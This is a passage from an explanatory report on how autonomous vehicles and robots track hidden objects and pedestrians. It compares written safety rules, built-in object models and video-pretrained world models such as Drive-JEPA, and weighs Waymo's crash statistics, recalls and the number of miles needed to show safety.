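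It slowed down more than necessary at one of them. The car had seen that part of a side road was empty before a passing vehicle blocked the view, but the planner kept no record of this and assumed that another vehicle might be right behind the obstruction. A place that was empty a moment ago stays empty until something has had time to reach it, and a planner that used this fact could drive faster with the same guarantee. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) shows how to calculate which places could be occupied, using a grid. At each step, the program marks every cell that a hidden road user could have reached from the cells where one might have been before. Tokmakov's tracker gives each cell a probability, so it can drop a child when her probability is spread thinly over many cells, whereas this method keeps every cell she could be in, however unlikely.

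Pedestrians make worst-case planning much harder. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) assumes that hidden vehicles may speed but stay in their lanes, while hidden pedestrians can be anywhere. On a street lined with parked vans, someone might run out from any gap, and a car that allowed for this at every gap would have to crawl. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) describes the trade-off that planners that weigh probabilities are less cautious but don't guarantee safety. A car can reduce the problem by planning its movements to improve its view, for instance by moving away from the parked vans as it approaches.

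### A list of objects that persists

*Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019) introduced ADEPT, a model with object permanence written into it. A trained network outlines the objects in each frame and reduces each one to a crude shape with a size, position, speed and rotation. A physics engine, like those in video games, then simulates how the objects will move next. PLATO also keeps a separate code for each object, but it learns how objects move.

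ADEPT keeps many slightly different versions of the scene at once, called *particles*. After each frame, it updates the weight $w$ of each version:

$$w_t \propto w_{t-1}\, p(o_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the scene in that version, and $p(o_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of what the network observed if that version is right. The program copies versions with high weights and drops those with low weights. When a ball is behind a screen, its absence from the picture doesn't lower the weights of the versions that include it, so the ball stays on the list.

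ADEPT allows a small chance at each step that an object appears, vanishes or changes speed for no reason. If every version included the ball, ADEPT couldn't recover when the ball disappeared. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability ADEPT gave to what it observed. Suppose versions in which the ball has vanished hold 1 percent of the weight. If the screen falls and nothing is there, the surprise is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$. If the ball is there, it is $-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01$.

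Smith and colleagues trained ADEPT's perception network on 1,000 computer-generated videos, trained three ordinary neural networks on the same videos, and compared them on eight violation-of-expectation tests. These are some of the results, as the percentage of pairs in which the impossible video was more surprising:

| What happens in the impossible video | ADEPT | Best learned model |
|---|---|---|
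| An object vanishes behind a screen | 83 | 52 |
| An object appears from nowhere | 77 | 63 |
| A screen swings through a hidden object and back | 73 | 84 |
| An object gets past a solid wall | 68 | 52 |
| Average of all eight tests | 79 | 63 |

ADEPT was also close to the level of human volunteers on six of the eight tests. In this direct comparison, written-in expectations did better than learned ones. But the learned models were from 2019 and trained on only 1,000 videos, while V-JEPA trained on about 2 million. On the object permanence tests in IntPhys, ADEPT scored 73 percent, and a small V-JEPA later scored 86 percent. The scoring may not match exactly, but learned models have probably caught up on tests like these. The scores don't show which design keeps a better record of hidden objects. V-JEPA 2 lost track of a hidden moving ball almost at once, which ADEPT's list is designed to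 prevent.

Smith and colleagues scored each video by its most surprising moment, wherever in the picture the surprise came from, so Xu and Cai's objection to whole-scene scores applies here too. But at least in the example trials that Smith and colleagues show, ADEPT's surprise score rose when the impossible event happened.

ADEPT's mistakes are easy to trace. In one video, an object ended up on the wrong side of a wall but close to where ADEPT had predicted, so the program treated the difference as a measurement error. A car with the same fault could still record a pedestrian as being on the pavement after she had stepped off the kerb. An engineer could fix this by changing how the program compares positions, whereas nobody knows which of V-JEPA's parameters to change when it loses track of a ball.

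### Starting with physics and psychology

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argue more broadly for starting a machine with knowledge like this. They say people approach new tasks with "start-up software" that includes intuitive physics and *intuitive psychology*, the expectation that other people have goals and pursue them efficiently. Their examples include PhysNet, a network that needed between 100,000 and 200,000 scenes to learn to predict whether towers of two to four blocks would fall. A person can judge that with far less practice, and can also work out what would happen if someone glued two of the blocks together.

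Intuitive psychology also offers a way to learn about danger without having an accident. Lake and colleagues describe someone watching an expert play *Frostbite*, a video game with hostile birds. The expert steers around the birds, so the viewer infers that they are harmful without touching one. Similarly, a model that treated drivers as people trying to avoid something could infer a hazard from hard braking, even if its camera didn't show one, whereas a model that learned only correlations from traffic might conclude that hard braking causes crashes.

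The researchers describe a way to do this that treats people as planners who choose efficient routes to their goals. Suppose 10 percent of the people on a pavement are heading for a bus stop across the road. If half of those people turn towards the kerb at a certain point, but only 5 percent of everyone else does, the chance that someone who turns there is heading for the bus stop is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 53\%$$

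This works less well for people who don't take efficient routes, such as small children.

Critics replied that people seem to learn quickly only because they have years of earlier experience. Lake and colleagues agree, and say this is their point. They take no side on whether infants are born with the knowledge or learn it. So they are arguing that a machine should have this knowledge before it learns to drive, which LeCun also wants. They are more doubtful than he is about how to get it. They suspect that training a fixed network by small adjustments may never produce such knowledge, however much data it gets, and suggest building some of it in.

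V-JEPA's results on IntPhys count against the most pessimistic version of that view. But Lake and colleagues also asked whether a network trained on video would cope with scenes unlike its training data, and V-JEPA's much lower score on IntPhys 2 suggests they were right to ask.

### Labels and warnings in words

Manufacturers can also have people label recordings to teach the machine what it needs to know. The label-free systems of 2025 and 2026 are still far behind systems trained on human labels at finding cyclists and at following hidden cars through street video. A company that already employs test drivers can probably afford to label some of its recordings.

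Text can supply warnings that video doesn't. A power cable lying across the road doesn't move, and recordings of drivers steering round it don't show what would happen to someone who touched it. A model can predict this scene perfectly without learning anything about electricity, but people have written that fallen cables can kill. A model trained on text and images might also recognise a school crossing and connect it with children running out, without needing footage of a child being hit.

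The warning is useful only if the system notices what it applies to. Gemini 2.5 Flash has certainly processed a lot of text about hidden objects, but it did little better than guessing on IntPhys 2, though newer models may do better. In the TriO researchers' test with odd objects on the road, searching by name covered fewer objects than a method based mainly on shape.

Unlabelled data also helps when labels are available. Goldshmidt and colleagues' small collision predictor did much better in unusual situations if it was trained on unlabelled driving video before labelled clips. The video helped the network recognise an approaching collision, although it learned what a collision was from the labels.

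### How they compare

| | Unforeseen cases | Ease of checking | Data needed | When assumptions fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules and worst-case planning | Rare movements within the assumed limits | Engineers can prove that the rules work | Little for the rules, but a map and good detectors | The proof no longer applies, and the car may not react in time |
| Built-in object model | New shapes, but only events its physics allows for | Engineers can read the list of objects | 1,000 videos for ADEPT | It may explain away what the camera shows |
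| Labels and language models | Things people have marked or written about | Tests on labelled examples | A lot of human work, much of it already done | It may miss the danger or describe it wrongly |
| Learning from unlabelled data | Possibly anything common enough in recordings | Tests and probes only | Very large recordings, plus something to define harm | It may predict an empty road and show no sign of error |

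Written rules handle unusual human behaviour well. A learned forecast gives a very low probability to a pedestrian stepping off the kerb without looking, but a worst-case planner leaves room for her anyway. The rules work badly when the danger depends on something other than distance and speed, as with the power cable.

The clearest advantage of written rules is that engineers can check proofs about them without driving anywhere. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours. A company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show by testing alone that its car is 1,000 times safer, and would have to start again whenever it changed the planning software. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argued that nobody could derive everything that follows from RSS's rules because they were stated in equations but not in a formal logic, so it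 expressed RSS's permissions and obligations in such a logic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to verify that cars following RSS don't collide front to back, and extended the proof to working code. The proof did not cover sideways movement, and no proof about planning can show that a camera will detect a child.

This evidence doesn't show whether written-in or learned expectations would prevent more accidents. Orzechowski and colleagues compared their planner only with one that ignored hidden vehicles, not with one that had learned where hidden vehicles are likely to be. Smith and colleagues did compare written-in and learned expectations, but they used videos in which no robot or vehicle had to brake.

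### A learned planner under a written check

Engineers can combine written rules with learning. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose training a policy by reinforcement learning to choose actions that give a comfortable ride along the right route, while Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules limit the commands the policy can send. The software calculates a separate limit for each nearby road user and applies the strictest. The researchers want the policy to drive well enough that it rarely reaches those limits.

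Orzechowski and colleagues' planner could use learned predictions in a similar way. Good predictions would let the car slow down early and gently instead of falling back on its braking plan, but the safety check wouldn't depend on them. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that calculates a path for making progress and a fallback path together. It sets speed limits based on where hidden vehicles could reach. The researchers tested it in simulation and on real vehicles at junctions with blocked views.

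A learned model could help most by choosing what to assume about hidden people, which RSS leaves open. The car might normally use the standard assumptions, but if the model recognised double-parked cars outside a school, it could make the car plan for a child running out. Designers could let the model make the assumptions more cautious, but never less. Then if the model lost track of a child, the car would still follow the standard rules, whereas a planner that relied entirely on the model would treat the road as empty. The car would also slow down unnecessarily whenever the model falsely detected danger.

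This arrangement can still fail if the learned planner and the written check get their list of objects from the same detector. When that detector misses a wheelchair user, the planner may choose a path through her and the check will approve it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent systems that can each detect any object. That protects her only if the two systems don't tend to miss the same people, and cameras and lidar can both have trouble detecting someone who is small, far away or partly behind a van.

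## Have robots and vehicles trained this way been shown to be safer?

Nobody appears to have shown that learning from unlabelled recordings makes vehicles crash less on real roads. In simulated tests, such training has improved overall driving, but its effect on collisions is small and inconsistent. Waymo's driverless taxis injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but it isn't possible to tell from their record how much unlabelled data contributed. For robots, the best evidence comes from the small trials in which safety filters prevented spilled sweets and falling towers. The tests of V-JEPA 2-AC counted completed tasks and did not measure harm.

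### Comparing a plan with a recording

The easiest way to test a driving system is to have it plan a path for a recorded scene and compare the plan with what the human driver did. Engineers call this an *open-loop test*, because the car never follows the plan. Many researchers use nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each. According to *EgoFSD* (2024), they usually report how far the planned path was from the driver's path and how often it would have led to a collision.

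To find the collision rate, a program moves the car along its planned path and checks whether it overlaps the recorded position of any other road user. The other road users can't react, so if the planner slows the car down, the recorded car behind carries on at its old speed and may drive through it. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that existing checks also kept the car facing the same way along the whole path, even when it turned, so they missed some collisions and counted others that would not have happened.

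A planner can also do well on these tests without any information about the road. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a simple planner that used the car's recent motion but no cameras or lidar. Its average path error was about 20 percent lower than that of planners that used sensors, but its collision rate was higher.

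The reason is that a car's recent motion already contains the driver's reactions. Suppose a driver travelling at 10 metres per second sees a pedestrian and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. A second later the car is doing 7 metres per second. A program that simply assumes the braking will continue predicts that the car will stop after another

$$\frac{7^2}{2 \times 3} \approx 8.2 \text{ metres}$$

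If the driver braked in time, this plan stops short of the pedestrian, even though the program cannot detect them. If the test had started a second earlier, before the driver braked, the same program would have planned to continue at full speed.

This weakness becomes obvious in a *closed-loop test*, where the plan controls a simulated car and the system has to deal with the results. *Drive-JEPA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison on one such test, Bench2Drive, in which Zhai's planner completed none of the 220 routes.

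*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop tests. It accepts that continuing straight is often good enough on nuScenes, but attributes this to the choice of scenes and measures, and notes that open-loop tests are fast. This is a fair defence of using them to compare early designs. The tests would be much harder to pass by continuing straight if each scene began just before a hazard appeared, but they still couldn't show whether a car recovers from its own small mistakes.

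### What video pretraining adds

Drive-JEPA offers the clearest comparison of a driving system with and without video pretraining. Wang and colleagues started with V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained it further on 330 hours of unlabelled video from forward-facing cameras. They then added a small network and trained it on the paths human drivers had taken, so that it could turn the encoder's output into a path.

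They tested it on NAVSIM, which is partway between open-loop and closed-loop. The system plans a path from a real recording, and a program simulates the car following it while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for each scene is

$$NC \times DAC \times \frac{5(EP + TTC) + 2C}{12}$$

$NC$ measures whether the car avoids causing a collision, $DAC$ whether it stays on the drivable area, $EP$ its progress, $TTC$ whether it avoids coming too close to a collision, and $C$ comfort. A car that gets 0.6 for progress and full marks for everything else scores 0.83, but any car with an $NC$ of zero scores zero overall.

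Wang and colleagues used the same small network with several encoders:

| Encoder | What it first learned from | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | Labelled photographs | 76.0 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled pictures | 76.1 |
| SigLIP | Pictures with text | 83.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mostly internet video | 86.1 |
| Drive-JEPA | The same, then driving video | 89.0 |

All the models except ResNet34 are similar in size, so the 10-point gap between DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2 is good evidence that training on video prediction suits driving better than training on still images alone. The driving video added another 2.9 points. But the score combines safety with progress and comfort, and most planners cause so few collisions on NAVSIM that the other parts of the score strongly affect the average.

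Two earlier planners, LAW and World4Drive, also learned by predicting future representations. Both scored 97.4 for avoiding collisions, compared with 98.7 for Drive-JEPA with its small network. If each missing point means a collision in 1 percent of scenes, Drive-JEPA halved the collision rate, from 2.6 to 1.3 percent. However, its encoder has 307 million parameters, compared with 21 million for theirs, and learned from about 16 times as much video. Those differences, rather than the training method, could explain some or all of the improvement.

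The complete Drive-JEPA system has a more complex planner. To train it, a program scored 8,192 possible paths in every training scene, checking each for collisions and broken rules. The planner learned from the best of these and from the human driver's path, and another network learned to predict the scores. In LeCun's terms, the world model came from unlabelled video and most of the cost came from a rule-based simulator, which needs the positions of everyone in the recording.

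Wang and colleagues report this system with ResNet34 and with their video-trained encoder, on two versions of NAVSIM:

| | Version 1, ResNet34 | Version 1, video-trained | Version 2, ResNet34 | Version 2, video-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes no collision | 98.2 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Doesn't come too close | 94.2 | 96.2 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Progress | 88.8 | 91.4 | 83.5 | 88.4 |
| Overall | 91.5 | 93.7 | 85.4 | 87.8 |

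The overall score rose by more than two points both times. The collision score improved on version 1 and got slightly worse on version 2. Another version 2 experiment added the training to an older planner in stages. Replacing ResNet34 with V-JEPA 2 left the collision score at 98.7, and training on the extra driving video then lowered it to 98.3 while raising progress from 86.6 to 89.1. The better encoder may therefore have helped the planner get further along the road at about the same risk, which is useful in a taxi but isn't a safety gain. The video-trained encoder is also about 15 times the size of ResNet34, so even the improvement on version 1 may come partly from size.

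In the fully closed-loop Bench2Drive test, Drive-JEPA completed 81 of 220 routes (36.8 percent) and the older planner, iPad, completed 73, so both failed on most routes. Wang and colleagues credit the improvement to the paths from the simulator rather than the video pretraining, but they don't report a version of this test that separates the two.

Even a large gain would have supported only part of LeCun's proposal. Drive-JEPA learns by prediction, but it doesn't use a world model while driving to predict what each possible action would lead to. *Auto-JEPA* (2026) goes a step further by predicting a representation of the car's own future path, which it uses to look up a similar path in a stored collection. That is closer to predicting what a good driver would do next than to predicting what would happen if the car did something else. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) is another attempt to build a complete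 driving system on LeCun's architecture.

A test made up of emergencies would measure safety better than an average over ordinary driving. NeuroNCAP is a closed-loop test of this kind. According to *PrismAD* (2026), it gives a car full marks for avoiding the collision and partial marks for hitting at a lower speed. Running Drive-JEPA on NeuroNCAP with and without its video pretraining would test fairly directly whether the pretraining helps in emergencies.

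### Generating the emergency

World models could make cars and robots safer even if no machine ever plans with one, because engineers can use them to create test scenes. Waymo, the British company Wayve and Google DeepMind's robotics team all use generated scenes this way. The basic method has four steps:

1. The tester starts from a recorded scene and changes something, for instance by adding a child between two parked vans. For a robot arm, the change might be a person's hand next to the cup it has to pick up.
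2. The world model generates what the machine's sensors would record.
3. The machine's software chooses an action, exactly as it would in the real world.
4. The world model generates the result of that action, and the loop continues until the machine has avoided the hazard or hit it.

An ordinary recording can't do this, because it shows only what followed from the original driver's actions. A generated scene also lets engineers repeat the same emergency at night, in rain or with the child running faster, without putting anyone at risk.

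How far engineers can trust generated tests depends on how well the results match reality. Suppose two versions of a robot's software fail in 10 and 20 percent of generated tests, but in only 5 and 10 percent of real ones. The generated tests correctly show which version is better, which is often all that engineers need, but they give double the real failure rate. For ordinary robot tasks, engineers can check both the ranking and the failure rates by running the same software in the real world. They can't do that with a child running into the road, but they can use dummies on a closed track or compare the model's output with recorded accidents.

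Generated scenes also contain the world model's faults. Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict1 often lost track of a ball in a moving box. A generator with that fault might make a child behind a van disappear permanently, and the car would pass the test because nobody stepped out. The tester can prevent this by specifying the child's position at each moment instead of leaving it to the model. Using the same world model for planning and testing would be riskier, since the child could be missing from both the plan and the test.

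Reconstructing real crashes avoids some of these problems. Waymo simulated its software in fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who set it off, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about situations that are too rare to study by waiting for them to happen on the road. However, Waymo was testing its own product, and the software did so well in the first role partly because some of the drivers it replaced had been speeding or drunk.

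Engineers would also like to find rare scenes in existing recordings, possibly by picking out clips where a world model made large prediction errors. *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026) tests whether V-JEPA 2's prediction error can rank driving clips for people to review, and its subtitle mentions the model's "limitations in evaluating novel driving data". That fits Xie and Alanwar's finding that, for magic tricks, the error followed the amount of movement rather than what had surprised people.

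### Waymo's record

The strongest evidence that any self-driving system is safer than people comes from public roads. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those it would expect from human drivers over the same distance:

| Crashes that caused | Compared with human drivers | Number fewer |
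|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer | 55 |
| Any reported injury | 82% fewer | 841 |
| An airbag to inflate in any vehicle | 82% fewer | 357 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% fewer | 87 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% fewer | 56 |

The figures in the first row amount to about three serious crashes for Waymo, where human drivers would have had about 58. The comparison includes every crash in which a Waymo hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault.

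Waymo counts its own crashes from reports it must file under US law, and human drivers' crashes from police records in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and adjusts the human rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. About 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It makes no such correction for serious-injury crashes or crashes that set off airbags, which if anything makes its cars look slightly worse in those comparisons. The methods have been peer reviewed, and anyone can download the data.

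The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the results don't show that a Waymo is safer than a careful, sober person. Many human drivers also have older cars, but this is unlikely to explain most of the difference. In a study Waymo carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, its cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

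*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an analysis by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. It counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. This measure differs from Waymo's and includes many crashes without injuries, so the lower percentage doesn't contradict the company's figures. IIHS also warned that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to track a large expansion.

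Some critics think the evidence doesn't yet justify a general claim. Zipper (2026) answers the question in his title, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, with "We Don't Know". In Streetsblog NYC (2026), Phil Koopman, a self-driving safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that a big software change can bring new problems. Waymo's total covers many software versions. The company replies that splitting the miles between versions would leave too few for reliable statistics, and that most of the miles are recent. The record is strong evidence about the fleet's driving so far in these cities, but a good average can hide a serious fault in the latest version.

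None of this shows what unlabelled data contributed. Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and lidar with detailed maps, and the company has people label recordings. Remote staff can supply information when a car is in an unusual situation. The cars also keep to speed limits and have no driver who might be drunk or looking at a phone. Those differences alone would prevent many of the crashes counted in the figures for human drivers. Waymo may well use self-supervised learning somewhere in its software, but a comparison with human drivers can't separate its effect from everything else.

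### Recalls and open investigations

Official records from 2025 and 2026 show how much the behaviour of Waymo's cars depends on what people wrote into their software. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), mentions a feature designed to keep the cars from holding up buses. Most of the reported violations came after Waymo said it had fixed the fault, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA therefore opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026. Waymo says it has had no citations over school buses since March.

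A recall over flooded roads involved cars that could detect a danger but might not stop for it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads a Waymo "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross. As a temporary fix, according to NHTSA, the company updated its maps and put tighter limits on driving in bad weather, neither of which required the cars to learn anything about water.

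The cars also drove at speed into freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says this happened because the software failed to recognise the zone, or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Better predictions might not have fixed the second problem, which is a fault in how the software weighs dangers against each other. California barred the company's cars from its freeways in November, and Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide.

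Waymo filed two more recalls that month. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that both cover all 4,488 of its vehicles. One deals with closed freeway lanes. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car had been following the officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes what may be the same crash, in Austin in May 2026. The car stopped where police were directing traffic, waited for the cross traffic to clear, then entered the junction and was in a collision at 8 mph. Nobody reported an injury.

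Of these cases, the one involving the officer comes closest to a failure of object permanence, since her instructions still apply when a lorry passes in front of her. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the software lost track of her or kept tracking her but responded wrongly. Federal investigations of the Santa Monica collision were still open in November.

### How many miles it takes

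Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough to judge deaths separately. The calculation behind this is short. If a fleet's true death rate is $r$ per mile, and deaths happen independently, the chance of driving $m$ miles without one is $e^{-rm}$. To rule out a rate of $r$ with 95 percent confidence, that chance has to fall to 5 percent:

$$e^{-rm} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

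If the US death rate is 1.2 per 100 million miles, a fleet needs to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that its own rate is lower. US roads have become safer, so a fleet now needs more miles. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which would require about 273 million miles. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* gives an early estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would require about 294 million.

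Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to these figures, but the calculation works only for a fleet with no deaths. A single death, whoever caused it, raises the requirement at the 2025 rate to about 430 million miles. The national rate is also a poor match for Waymo because it includes freeways and country roads. It also counts deaths per mile driven by all vehicles. Because crashes often involve several vehicles, a fleet that counted every fatal crash involving one of its cars would look worse by comparison.

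Passing this test would show only that the cars are no more deadly than average. If their true death rate were 20 percent lower than the 2025 rate, researchers would need about 17 billion miles of driving to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That would take about 80 years at Waymo's pace in the second quarter of 2026, when its cars went from just over 220 million miles to their June total (Waymo, 2026). Serious injuries are far more common than deaths, so Waymo can already draw conclusions about them.

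### An experiment that would isolate the effect

To find out what unlabelled data adds, researchers would have to build two versions of one vehicle that differ only in whether the encoder starts from random numbers or first learns to predict unlabelled driving video. Both would have the same network size, labelled examples, sensors, maps, cost function and written checks. A third version would also use its world model to compare actions before choosing one, since Drive-JEPA leaves out that part of LeCun's proposal. The researchers would train each version several times, because two training runs of the same design can differ by more than the few tenths of a point that separate collision scores on NAVSIM.

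Researchers could then run every version through the same closed-loop emergencies, including people who walk behind vans and people who were already behind them when the car arrived. They would need to measure unnecessary braking and progress as well as collisions and impact speeds, because a version could otherwise look safer just by driving very slowly. If the plain version hit someone in 10 percent of the scenes and pretraining cut this to 8 percent, they would need about 3,200 scenes per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Running that many scenes is easy in a simulator.

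Such a comparison isn't practical on the road. Waymo's cars have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. To detect a 20 percent reduction with the same reliability, each of two versions would have to drive more than 500 million miles, nearly twice what the whole fleet has driven so far. A company could get an answer sooner by assigning the versions to its cars at random and counting near misses and emergency stops, but it would first have to show that fewer of these means fewer injuries.
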